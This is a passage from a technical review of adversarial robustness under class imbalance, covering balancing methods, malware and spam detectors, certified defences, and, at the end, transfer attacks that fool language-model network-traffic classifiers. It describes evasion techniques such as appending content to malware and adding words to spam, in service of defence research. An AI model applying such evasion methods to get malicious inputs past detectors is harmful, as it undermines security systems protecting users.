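Adversarial training made the network considerably worse at recognising ordinary photographs of cats, but it did not make cats easier to attack. The attack had already succeeded on every image of every class in the ordinary network, so robust accuracy was zero for all classes and any difference between them was hidden. After adversarial training, the gap in robust accuracy between cats and automobiles was 48 points. A smaller test budget might have revealed a gap in the ordinary network too.

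Clean error rose for all ten classes, although the simple model predicts that it should fall for the easier class. Xu and colleagues explain this by extending the model with features that an attacker can reverse, similar to the weak features in Hu and colleagues' example. They also found similar class differences with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to inputs and guarantees a level of robustness.

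Benz and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training seemed to increase class differences. In their experiments, these differences had little to do with the distinction between robust and non-robust features. This fits the theorem, in which dropping weak features harms both classes equally when their counts and spreads are the same.

### Larger training budgets

Comparing adversarially trained networks with one another avoids some of the difficulty with the ordinary network's zero robust accuracy. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and then attacked them all with a budget of 16/255. These are the robust accuracies of one network design, ResNet50, under one-step FGSM:

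| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Here the weaker classes lost robust accuracy while the average rose. The standard deviation across the ten classes grew from 11 to 20 percentage points. The table does not include clean accuracy, so the attack success rate for each class is unknown.

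The evidence from stronger attacks is harder to interpret. Under 20-step PGD, the same networks' average robust accuracy rose from 3.3% to 23.9%, and the standard deviation across classes rose from about 3 to 12 points. Some widening was almost inevitable, because classes can't differ much when the average is only 3.3%. As a proportion of the average, the spread fell. Ma and colleagues give individual class results only for FGSM, so they don't establish whether cats also lost robust accuracy under PGD.

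For two normally distributed classes, one theorem states that the variance between their robust accuracies grows with the training budget when one class is at least as spread out as the other. The wide and narrow curves are an exception. With a test budget of 1, the wide class starts with slightly higher robust accuracy, and a training budget of about 0.18 closes the gap, with both classes at 78.8%. The wide class falls behind only at larger training budgets. The theorem therefore holds only if the wide class is less robust from the start.

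Another of their theorems compares adversarial with ordinary training for classes of equal spread. Hu and colleagues object that its proof has a gap between two equations and that its last inequality is false for small budgets. The conclusion still holds in this simple model because adversarial training moves the threshold further towards the smaller class, which must lower that class's robust accuracy and raise the other's. If the classes also have the same number of examples, the threshold stays in the middle and no gap appears. This part of the theory therefore concerns class imbalance, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiments used equal counts.

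### Do recent robust models show the same pattern?

Shah and colleagues found that, across 22 models, those with higher overall robustness tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes. But the models' guaranteed scores cannot fall below zero, which limits how large the gap can be in a weak model. The models also differed in design and training data, so the correlation, unlike the experiments by Ma and colleagues, does not isolate the effect of the training budget.

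Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Depending on the benchmark track, the robust models were on average 7.7 to 29.5 points less accurate on clean inputs than the best ordinary model, or 4.0 to 14.0 points less accurate when both had the same architecture. Bunzel does not break these losses down by class. In the network that Xu and colleagues tested, the average loss was about 10 points, but losses ranged from 3 points for ships to 24 for cats, so an average loss of this size can hide a large class gap.

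When data is imbalanced, the gap may also grow because a neural network's attacked training inputs depend on the current model. The attack in the two-curve example, by contrast, shifts scores by the same amount wherever the threshold is. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Taming the Long Tail* that a model biased towards the majority class can generate biased attacks, and that training on these worsens the imbalance. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) also says that the attack step may amplify the bias. Both groups adjust training to counter this, for example with class-specific budgets or weights.

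In the two-curve example at 20/80, adversarial training widens the gap in attack success from 14 to 27 points. An easy way to test this prediction on real two-class detectors would be to break down the results from Marchiori and colleagues by class.

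## Whether balancing the training set reduces vulnerability

If an imbalanced training set pushes the decision boundary towards the minority class, giving both classes equal weight should push it back. Attacks on minority inputs would then succeed less often and attacks on majority inputs more often. In the two-curve example, balancing can only move the threshold, so this trade is unavoidable. A real network also learns its features from the training data, so balancing could make both classes less vulnerable, or both more vulnerable.

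### Moving the threshold back to zero

At a class ratio of 20/80, ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.35. Balancing moves it to 0, where it would be if the classes were equal in size. The next table compares the two thresholds for an attack with a budget of 1. The error counts are for 1,000 test inputs, 200 of them from the minority class.

| | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Minority attack success | 22% | 14% |
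| Majority attack success | 8% | 14% |
| Errors before attack, minority / majority | 10 / 8 | 5 / 18 |
| Errors under attack, minority / majority | 51 / 71 | 32 / 127 |
| Average robust accuracy, weighted 20/80 | 87.7% | 84.1% |
| Average robust accuracy, weighted equally | 82.7% | 84.1% |

Balancing shifts vulnerability from the minority class to the majority class, so whether it helps depends on which class's inputs the attacker alters. If attackers alter only minority inputs, balancing reduces misclassifications of those inputs by about 20 but adds about 10 errors on unaltered majority inputs. If attackers alter only majority inputs, balancing adds 56 errors.

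With adversarial training, the threshold is 0.69 before balancing, so balancing makes a larger correction. It lowers attack success on the minority class from 31% to 14% and raises it on the majority class from 4% to 14%.

The two rates are equal only because the curves have the same shape. When one class was wide and the other narrow, with equal counts, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time against the wide class and 19.4% against the narrow one. A threshold of about −0.11 would make both rates 16%, but it cannot be calculated from class counts. Equalizing the rates requires measuring attack success on each class and setting the threshold accordingly.

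### What each balancing method does to the boundary

When the classes overlap, most balancing methods move the decision boundary in much the same way. Their effects differ more when a classifier can fit its training data perfectly.

**Removing majority examples** works in both cases. In the earlier example with separable samples of 5,000 and 100 points, attacks succeeded against about 8% of the minority class and 0.5% of the majority. Cutting the majority sample to 100 points centres the threshold on average and brings both rates to just under 3%. A threshold fixed at 0 would bring them closer to 2%, but with so few points the threshold varies between samples. A network would also miss any useful features it could have learned from the discarded examples.

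**Repeating minority examples** and **reweighting the loss** both multiply the minority class's contribution to the training loss. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* includes a lemma on where this puts the boundary for two normally distributed classes. In the two-curve example, with R majority examples for each minority example and a weight of w on the minority class, it gives

t = ln(R / w) / 4

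A weight equal to the class ratio puts the threshold at 0, and a larger weight moves it past the middle. But on separable data, neither method changes the maximum-margin boundary.

SMOTE creates synthetic minority examples by placing new points on the line between a minority example and one of its nearest minority neighbours. A linear score at the new point lies between the scores of the two originals, so the new point cannot be closer to a flat boundary than both of them. SMOTE therefore does not move a linear maximum-margin boundary, though it can move the boundary when the classes overlap or the classifier is nonlinear. But points placed between neighbours tend to be less spread out than real examples, so they may underrepresent the outlying minority inputs that are easiest to push across the boundary.

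**Moving the threshold** after training doesn't change the features or their weights. In the two-curve example, the log odds that an input belongs to the minority class are 4x − ln R, where x is its score, so adding ln R cancels the effect of the class ratio. In a network with very large scores, this correction would change almost nothing, so it is safer to choose the threshold on held-out data.

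**Class-specific margins** keep the boundary further from the minority class even when the model already classifies every training example correctly. **Class-specific training budgets** apply only to adversarial training. A larger budget for the minority class moves its attacked training examples further towards the majority class, so the boundary has to move in that direction too to classify them correctly.

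### Class weights fade in ordinary training

The prediction that class weights stop mattering on separable data comes from linear models. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested it on deep networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of images the networks labelled as dogs depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relationship remained.

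Networks trained with 17 different weightings gave the same label to a test image 82% of the time on average. Networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement more likely, but it still suggests that even extreme weights changed little. The effect of weighting also faded when BERT, a language model, was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases.

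Two common training techniques restored part of the effect of class weights: a penalty on large network weights, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The effect of a class weight of 50 therefore depends on settings unrelated to the class ratio. Removing examples, in contrast, had a lasting effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the influence of class weights faded in networks trained on two-class CIFAR-10 data for 500 passes through the training set.

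These experiments measured ordinary predictions, not attacks, but they imply that reweighting would do little to protect the minority class in a network trained for a long time without a penalty on large weights. Reweighting might help in a network with such a penalty, but how much is hard to predict.

The malware and domain experiments provide the closest evidence from attacks on ordinarily trained two-class detectors. Grosse and colleagues in effect repeated malware examples, and Chernikova and Oprea's detector, trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign domains, resembles one trained after removing most benign domains. Both changes generally made attacks that start from malicious examples less successful, but neither group measured whether the changes harmed the benign class.

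Image experiments add little evidence about balancing because ordinary networks usually have no robustness to compare. Wu and colleagues trained one on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, and it correctly classified 77.2% of clean images but 0.0% of images attacked with PGD at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

This evidence does not cover SMOTE. The resampling method that Wu and colleagues tested repeats existing images, and *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* leaves resampling to future work.

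### Reweighting can fail in adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks react much more strongly to class weights. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* demonstrates this with two CIFAR-10 classes, using 5,000 images of cats and 50 of horses. The researchers varied the weight on horses from 1 to 200 and measured accuracy with and without a PGD attack. These are approximate results for adversarial training:

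| Weight on horses | Horses correct, before / after attack | Cats correct, before / after attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 150 | 60% / 50% | 60% / 50% |

With no weighting, the network labelled everything as a cat. A weight of 150 made robust accuracy equal for the two classes, but the average stayed at 50%, no better than chance. At a weight of 200, robust accuracy on cats fell below that on horses. Three other pairs of classes gave similar results. With ordinary training, by contrast, larger weights improved accuracy on the minority class and only slightly reduced it on the majority class.

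This experiment would look very different if only attack success rates were reported. In the first row, the rate is 0% for cats and undefined for horses, because the network recognised no horses even before the attack. In the second row, both rates are about 17%. A reader might conclude that reweighting had made cats vulnerable and done nothing for horses.

The paper's explanation is that adversarial training separates the classes poorly. A theorem for two normally distributed classes supports this. It shows that when the class ratio is large enough, weighting the minority class by that ratio adds more errors on the majority class if the classes are hard to separate than if they are easy to separate.

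For the two curves at 1:50, moving the threshold to 0 raises the majority error from 0.1% to 2.3% if the centres are at ±2, and from 0.2% to 15.9% if they are at ±1. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 brings the centres from ±2 to ±1, so its training loss reflects the second case. It also makes the threshold more sensitive to the weight, because the formula becomes t = ln(R / w) / 2. A weight twice as large as intended then moves the threshold by 0.35 instead of 0.17.

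Poor separation may not fully explain the results for cats and horses. In the two-curve example, a threshold of 0 gives 84% robust accuracy on both classes at any ratio, far above chance. Training on only 50 horses may give a network too little information about the class, and class weights can't add more. The experiment did not include a network trained on 50 cats and 50 horses, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

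The same paper's results on all ten CIFAR-10 classes suggest that a shortage of training images affects a class's robustness. Five classes had 5,000 training images each, and the other five had either 500 or 50. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD, with the figures for the large classes calculated from the published averages.

| Images in small classes | Training | Small classes | Large classes | All classes |
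|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | No weights | 14.2% | 59.7% | 37.0% |
| 500 | Class weights | 42.2% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| 50 | No weights | 1.6% | 59.2% | 30.4% |
| 50 | Class weights | 10.3% | 40.8% | 25.6% |

Class weights lowered robust accuracy on the large classes by about 19 points in both settings. They raised it on the small classes by 28 points at 10:1, where each small class had 500 images, but by only 9 points at 100:1, where each had 50. Average robust accuracy therefore rose at 10:1 and fell at 100:1.

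To improve this trade-off, the paper proposes SRAT, which adds a second training loss that pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The class weights take effect only after 160 of 200 training passes. At a class imbalance of 100:1, the best version raised robust accuracy to 18.9% on the small classes and 33.5% overall. Another method, which combined late weighting with larger margins for small classes, had already reached 16.3% and 31.4%, so the extra loss accounted for only part of the improvement.

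### Correcting the bias without adding images

In 2021, Wu and colleagues tried to reduce adversarial training's bias towards large classes without collecting more data. They tested more than a dozen existing balancing methods on an imbalanced CIFAR-10 set whose largest class had 50 times as many images as its smallest. The next table covers the main types of method. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

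| Balancing method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 28.2% | 55% |
| Repeating images | 58.6% | 24.3% | 59% |
| Class weights | 64.3% | 29.0% | 55% |
| Class-specific margins | 63.2% | 28.7% | 55% |
| Class bias during training | 74.5% | 30.6% | 59% |
| Class bias after training | 74.3% | 30.5% | 59% |

The class bias is the many-class version of moving the threshold. After training, it subtracts a multiple of ln n from each class's score, where n is the number of training images in the class. During training, it instead adds this term to the scores inside the loss, so the network has to produce higher scores for small classes to compensate. Both versions worked about equally well.

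With the bias correction, the network recognised 12 more images per hundred, but only about 2 more remained correct under attack. Robust accuracy and the attack success rate both rose. Most of the newly recognised images were evidently close to the decision boundary. The averages don't show which classes gained or lost. Balancing may have lowered attack success on small classes and raised it on large ones.

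Some methods seemed to work much better than they did. Dividing each class's final-layer weights by a power of its image count raised robust accuracy under PGD from 29.3% to 39.1%, but under AutoAttack it stayed at 28.2%. The division rescaled the network's scores, which weakened PGD without making the network more robust. Very large scores make the gradient vanish. Very small scores give every class nearly the same probability, so the gradient points towards an average of all the wrong classes instead of the nearest one. A two-class network has only one wrong class, so this averaging cannot occur, but its gradients can still vanish.

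Wu and colleagues then built RoBal. Its final layer compares only the angles between an image's features and each class's weights, so differences in their lengths can no longer favour large classes. RoBal also uses class-specific margins during training and can add a class bias afterwards. The version tuned for robustness reached 74.5% clean accuracy and 32.0% under AutoAttack, about 1.5 points more than the class bias alone.

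Training on the same imbalanced images with RoBal made accuracy more even across classes, both with and without an attack. The small classes had no more images than before, so part of their weakness must have come from the biased decision boundary rather than from scarce data.

### REAT and TAET

Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, found that some of RoBal's measured robustness came from vanishing gradients. When they multiplied its scores by 10 before computing each attack, its robust accuracy under PGD fell from 38.5% to 33.5% at an imbalance ratio of 50:1.

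Their own method, REAT, has two parts. One tries to change the attacks used in training, because a network trained on imbalanced data misclassifies most attacked images into the large classes. The other adds a penalty that separates the features of the smallest classes from those of the rest. They compared REAT with other methods using one network design, ResNet-18, and the same 50:1 version of CIFAR-10:

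| Method, all with adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights | 55.3% | 28.3% |
| Class-specific margins | 52.7% | 28.0% |
| Class bias during training | 67.0% | 31.2% |
| RoBal | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| REAT | 67.3% | 32.1% |

The simple class bias accounts for most of the improvement over class weights. At 10:1, REAT and RoBal were level at about 39.3%.

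The first part of REAT multiplies the loss for each image by a positive class weight before computing the attack. This can do little for a two-class detector, where every misclassified minority input must end up in the majority class. It is also unclear why it would help with ten classes, because the weight does not change the sign of the gradient, and a standard PGD step under the maximum norm uses only the sign. On its own, this part raised robust accuracy from 31.2% to 31.7%, a difference no larger than the uncertainty between training runs.

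Li and colleagues conclude that the smallest classes contain too little data for robustness. REAT did not match the results they could achieve with a balanced training set.

Class counts also don't always show which classes need help. *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a network trained with the class bias still did badly on cats, the fourth-largest class in the data. The paper's method uses the training loss to find weak classes. It averages the loss over classes and adds penalties for differences between the class losses. With two classes, one of these penalties is a quarter of the squared difference between their losses. This would suit a detector whose larger class is the more vulnerable one, but the paper tests only datasets with seven or more classes.

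TAET trains on unaltered images for the first 40 passes and on attacked images for the remaining 60. At 10:1 on CIFAR-10, its average robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.6%, compared with 25.3% for the class bias and 24.3% for adversarial training without balancing. Results for trucks, the smallest class, show how attack success changed under PGD:

| Method | Trucks correct before attack | Trucks correct after attack | Attack success |
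|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 54% | 10% | 81% |
| Class bias | 66% | 19% | 71% |
| TAET | 77% | 27% | 65% |

Here balancing helped the smallest class on every measure. The figures for trucks are all whole percentages, so the test set probably contained about 100 trucks. If so, the model classified nine more trucks correctly under attack with the class bias than with no balancing. On a real set of skin-lesion images with a 59:1 imbalance, TAET's lead over the class bias shrank to 0.7 points.

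Results from different papers are hard to combine, even when the dataset, class ratio, network design and attack all match. At a 10:1 class ratio, Li and colleagues measured REAT's robust accuracy at 39.3%, while Wang and colleagues measured 22.7%. One probable reason is that Li and colleagues kept the version of each network that was most robust on the test set, while Wang and colleagues used the final version. Robustness often peaks and then declines during adversarial training, and with the class bias, for example, it peaked around the 25th of 100 passes.

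### Giving each class its own training budget

The methods so far attack every class with the same budget during training. In *Taming the Long Tail* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues use a larger budget for small classes and a smaller one for large classes. They analyse a linear classifier for two normally distributed classes and derive budgets that put the boundary in the middle. In the two-curve example, their condition becomes

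(2 − majority budget)² − (2 − minority budget)² = 2 ln R

The terms in brackets are the distances of the two centres from the middle after the training attack. At 20/80, a majority budget of 0.2 and a minority budget of 1.32 satisfy the condition and move the threshold to 0. A test attack with a budget of 1 then succeeds against 14% of each class. With only one feature, unequal training budgets have exactly the same effect as moving the threshold directly.

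For budgets between 0 and 2, the left side of the equation is at most 4, so the condition has no solution once R exceeds about 7.4. At 1:50, for example, no pair of budgets in that range would centre the threshold. The condition is easier to meet when a classifier combines many useful features, because the attack then moves the total score further relative to its natural spread.

Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks in a method called RobustLT. Each class's budget grows with the square root of the logarithm of its imbalance, while the average over the training set stays at the usual level. A setting α controls how unequal the budgets are. They set α to 0.3, which on a 50:1 version of CIFAR-10 gives the largest class 0.7 times the usual budget and the smallest about 1.6 times. All budgets start at zero and rise gradually during training.

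RobustLT was tested alone and with AT-BSL, which combines adversarial training with the class bias. This version of AT-BSL also uses extra data augmentation. The next table gives robust accuracy under PGD at an imbalance ratio of 100:1. The figures for the two largest classes are derived from the published averages.

| Training | Two largest classes | Eight smaller classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
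| Adversarial training | 82.4% | 10.9% | 25.2% |
| With RobustLT | 81.2% | 13.7% | 27.2% |
| AT-BSL | 69.1% | 26.4% | 34.9% |
| AT-BSL with RobustLT | 67.1% | 32.3% | 39.3% |

Without the class bias, RobustLT made only a small difference. Adding it to AT-BSL raised the smaller classes by 6 points and lowered the largest by 2. A gap of 35 points remained, whereas the theory for two classes predicts none. Some of the gain may come from raising the budgets gradually, so the table does not isolate the effect of unequal budgets.

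Studies also disagree on how the older methods rank. In these tests, AT-BSL was more robust than TAET at imbalance ratios of both 10:1 and 100:1, but Wang and colleagues found the reverse. Zhang and colleagues used a larger network, and the data augmentation may have helped AT-BSL.

RobustLT's budget formula would need adjusting for a two-class detector. With two classes, the square root and logarithm cancel, and the minority budget becomes (1 − α + α/p) times the usual one, where p is the minority share. With α at 0.3, this is 2.2 times the usual budget when the minority class is 20% of the data, and 16 times when it is outnumbered 50 to 1. For images with a usual budget of 8/255, the 16-fold increase would let the training attack change every pixel by up to half the full brightness range.

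## When attackers need only one direction

Whether balancing helps depends on which class attackers start from. People who send malware or spam start from malicious inputs and want them labeled benign. They gain nothing when a detector blocks a harmless file. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, argue that overall robustness may therefore be the wrong standard for security systems, because training for it uses much of a network's capacity to prevent changes that no attacker wants. Chernikova and Oprea reasoned similarly when they attacked only malicious domains.

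In the two-curve example, suppose malicious inputs make up 20% of the data, and an attacker with a budget of 1 alters all of them but no benign inputs. The malicious scores then centre on +1, while the benign scores remain centred on −2. Setting the weighted curves equal gives ln 4 = 3t + 1.5, so the best threshold, t, is about −0.04. This is the extreme case of class-specific training budgets, with a benign budget of zero.

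| Training | Threshold | Malicious attack success | Benign attack success | False alarms without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 22% | 8% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial, both directions | 0.69 | 31% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, malicious inputs only | −0.04 | 13% | 15% | 2.5% |

Training against the one attack that matters cuts its success rate to 13%, but it also causes more false alarms on benign inputs. Real detectors can have the same problem. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), earlier work found that retraining a malware classifier on attacked examples drastically increased its false positive rate.

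### Who gains from a false alarm

The author of a harmless program has no reason to make it look like malware, but someone else might. Biggio and colleagues distinguish integrity violations, in which malicious inputs get through, from availability violations, in which legitimate users lose access because the system mistakes their inputs for malicious ones. A company might want a spam filter to block a competitor's newsletters, and a politician might want a detector to label a genuine video as generated.

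False alarms can also help a malware author indirectly. If a detector flags too many harmless files, its operator may raise the threshold. In the table above, raising it from −0.04 to 0.69 would increase the success rate of attacks on malicious inputs from 13% to 31%.

Unlike malware authors, these attackers have to alter an input that belongs to someone else. A competitor cannot easily rewrite a newsletter on its way to the reader, but could generate suspicious connections to a harmless domain.

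Han and Rubinstein showed that attacks of this kind work in the laboratory with legitimate email, and Carlini and Farid showed the same with real photographs. Neither experiment shows how often attackers do this in practice, which an operator would need to know before investing in defenses for both directions.

### Detectors whose score can only rise

A malware author can easily add an unused library to a program, but removing something the program needs may break it. Monotonic detectors account for this by ensuring that adding features never lowers the score g. If every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x, then g(x′) ≥ g(x).

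Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the features it finds and flags any program that scores at least 4. A malicious program with two suspicious features, worth 3 and 2, scores 5 and is flagged. If the detector gives some common library a weight of −2, importing that library lowers the score to 3, and the malware goes undetected. A monotonic detector has no negative weights, so importing the library can't lower the score. But an attacker can still get a harmless program with a score of 3 flagged by adding the feature worth 2.

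Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotonic detector from decision trees, using data on 1.1 million programs. They determined which way an attacker could easily change each kind of feature. They dropped features that are easy to change both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept about 100,000 of 200,000. An attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but cannot forge one, so the researchers set that feature to 1 when the signature is missing. Stripping the signature from a harmless program can then only raise its score or leave it unchanged.

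At each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained detectors on earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. The monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware on average, with false alarms on 1.0% of benign programs. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6%, with false alarms on 0.9%. Incer and colleagues interpret the difference of about 13 points as the detection lost in exchange for security, but it also reflects the monotonic detector having only half the features.

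A defender can recover most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging any program that either one flags. One such pair caught 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms. The monotonic detector caught 56% of the malware, and an attacker cannot hide those programs by adding to them. An attacker could still hide the 17% that only the other detector caught.

### Non-negative neural networks

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues gave neural networks the same property by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole model but can only add content. The attacker appended an unused section to malware, or added words common in legitimate messages to spam. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary model and the second is for the non-negative one.

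| Classifier | Evasion under attack | Accuracy without an attack | Malicious inputs caught without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes | 95.4% → 0.6% | 94.1% → 89.4% | 97.2% → 88.8% |
| Malware model using six-byte sequences | 100% → 0% | 95.5% → 91.1% | 98.7% → 88.5% |
| Spam filter, 2006 data | 100% → 0% | 96.5% → 82.6% | 99.3% → 82.0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 data | 100% → 0% | 99.7% → 93.6% | 99.9% → 94.0% |

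Seven added words were enough to get every message past the ordinary 2006 spam filter, and four were enough for the 2007 one. The non-negative filters stopped this attack completely, but the 2006 version missed 18% of unaltered spam, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary filter. At those rates, switching filters reduces missed spam only if more than about 17% of spammers would otherwise use the attack. For the 2007 data, the threshold is about 6%.

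In theory, no malware should have evaded the non-negative MalConv, but 0.6% did because the network's input includes more than the file. MalConv fills the space after a short file with a special padding value, and training had made this value count as slightly malicious, probably because malware files were smaller on average. Appending a section to the file replaced some of the padding, which removed slightly malicious values from the network's input.

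The guarantee also requires the network to compute only one score, for maliciousness. If a network computes a score for each class and compares them, added content can push the benign score above the malicious one, even with non-negative weights. Fleshman and colleagues therefore use a single output for two-class tasks.

Other designs apply the same idea to different inputs. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, replicated the Android experiments of Grosse and colleagues, made a network fully resistant to added features, and then relaxed the weight restriction to regain accuracy. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the rule to logs of a running program, where each new line can only raise the probability that the program is malicious. Harmless activity therefore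 cannot lower that probability for malware or for a benign program that has done something unusual.

### Attacks that additions do not cover

Microsoft explains that an attacker can still evade a monotonic model by removing malicious features. Incer and colleagues assume that this takes a lot of work, because the malware would need another way to do the same job. They do not claim to stop an attacker who is willing to rewrite the malware, and they do not consider attackers who tamper with the training data.

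Malware authors also use packers, tools that hide a program's contents. Incer and colleagues count the use of any packer as a suspicious feature because they assume that malware already using one has a reason to keep it. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing out of their tests and suggest analysing the program's behaviour as it runs. Their spam experiments also exclude messages that the sender has rewritten from scratch.

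Even the protection against additions may be weaker than the original tests suggested. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies that got malware past the non-negative MalConv by appending content. The paper's own detector uses a graph of the functions in a program instead of the raw bytes. It fully resisted injected benign code only when both parts of the network had non-negative weights.

### A guarantee for one class

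Monotonic detectors protect against additions of any size but not against removals. Another approach is to provide a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no change smaller than some radius, in any direction, can alter the classifier's answer for a given input. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) provides certificates only for one "sensitive" class, such as malware.

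Their classifier first applies a simple transformation φ to the input and then computes a convex score g, meaning that the graph of g curves upwards or is straight. A positive score means malicious. The certified radius of an input x that the classifier labels malicious is

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) × ‖∇g(φ(x))‖\*)

The numerator is the score, and Lip(φ) is an upper limit on how much φ can stretch distances. The last term measures how fast the score can fall per unit of budget. Under the maximum norm, for example, it is the sum of the absolute slopes.

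The proof relies on a convex function never falling below its tangent. For example, if g(x) = x² − 1, with a single feature and no transformation, inputs beyond −1 or +1 are malicious. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, which gives a certified radius of 8/6, or 1.33. The boundary is 2 away, so the certificate is safe but understates the distance. At the benign input x = 0.5, the score is −0.75 and the slope is 1. The tangent reaches zero after 0.75, but the score curves upwards and reaches zero after only 0.5. The same calculation would therefore overstate the safety of a benign input.

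The certified radius also depends on the classification threshold. Moving the threshold to label more inputs malicious increases the radius of every malicious input but causes more errors on benign ones. A classifier that labeled everything malicious would have infinite radii but misclassify every benign input. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore compare methods at thresholds where each is equally accurate on both classes without an attack.

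The method's main advantage is speed. On CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, computing a certificate took 0.0018 seconds, compared with about 5.8 seconds for three versions of randomised smoothing. When the budget capped the total change summed over all pixels, the certified radii were similar to or larger than those of every competing method. With a Euclidean budget, they were generally slightly smaller than those from smoothing with Gaussian noise.

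On malware images with one pixel per byte, a radius of r under the total-change budget means that altering any r bytes will not let an attacker escape detection. However, this test separated one malware family from 24 others and included no benign programs. Pfrommer and colleagues warn that merely reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes.

Researchers trained classifiers for all 90 ordered pairs of MNIST digits, so that for any two digits, one network certified the first and another certified the second. The choice of which digit to certify made little difference to the median certified radius in most pairs, with exceptions such as 1 and 9. For cats and dogs, the choice mattered more when the researchers left out the transformation φ and did not augment the training images. Test accuracy was then 57.3% with cats as the sensitive class and 63.9% with dogs.

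### Putting a cost on each direction

Cost-sensitive robustness lets a designer decide how much each direction matters instead of choosing a special kind of network. Zhang and Evans use a table of costs, with one entry for each true class and each wrong label an attacker might want. For a two-class detector in which only malicious-to-benign errors matter, their training objective becomes

average ordinary loss + α × average over malicious inputs of ln(1 + C·e^(−J(x)))

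C is the penalty for missing a malicious input, and α sets how much weight robustness gets relative to ordinary accuracy. J(x) is a lower bound on how far the malicious score stays above the benign score under any permitted change. If J(x) is negative, the input isn't guaranteed to be classified as malicious after such a change. Benign inputs appear only in the ordinary loss, so training doesn't protect them from attack.

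The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of inputs in the protected classes that lack a guarantee. It can include inputs that no attack would flip, because J is only a bound. Zhang and Evans compared networks trained to resist every change of class with networks trained to resist only selected changes, using maximum-norm budgets of 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Protected change | Robust error, trained on all changes | Robust error, trained on the protected change | Clean error, all → protected |
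|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 to 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| MNIST, 8 to any digit | 22.3% | 5.8% | 3.4% → 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, frog to bird | 19.9% | 1.2% | 31.8% → 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10, animal to vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% → 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, vehicle to animal | 12.1% | 8.0% | 31.8% → 27.6% |

The last two rows come closest to a two-class task with a choice of direction. Animals were less secure than vehicles with general training, but slightly more secure when each direction had its own specially trained network. Which group is more secure can therefore depend on what the designer chose to protect.

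Clean error also fell on CIFAR-10, but the narrower defence may not be the only reason, because the new objective includes an ordinary loss on unaltered images and the general training did not. The table also doesn't show how vulnerable each specially trained network became to the changes it was not trained to resist.

### Attack traffic and all traffic

When an attacker needs only one direction, the average success rate over all classes can understate the danger. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, measured both that average and the success rate in one direction. Seven large language models classified the type of traffic from descriptions of network connections. Li computed the attacks on a surrogate made of decision trees and changed only features that the sender controls, such as the number of bytes sent. The table gives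 success rates for the PGD-style transfer attack, averaged over the models that performed acceptably on each dataset.

| Dataset | Number of classes | Success on all traffic | Success on attack traffic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 5 | 28.6% | 39% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 10 | 29.3% | 41% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 4 | 69.1% | 78% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 5 | 54.0% | 64% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 3 | 30.8% | 57% |

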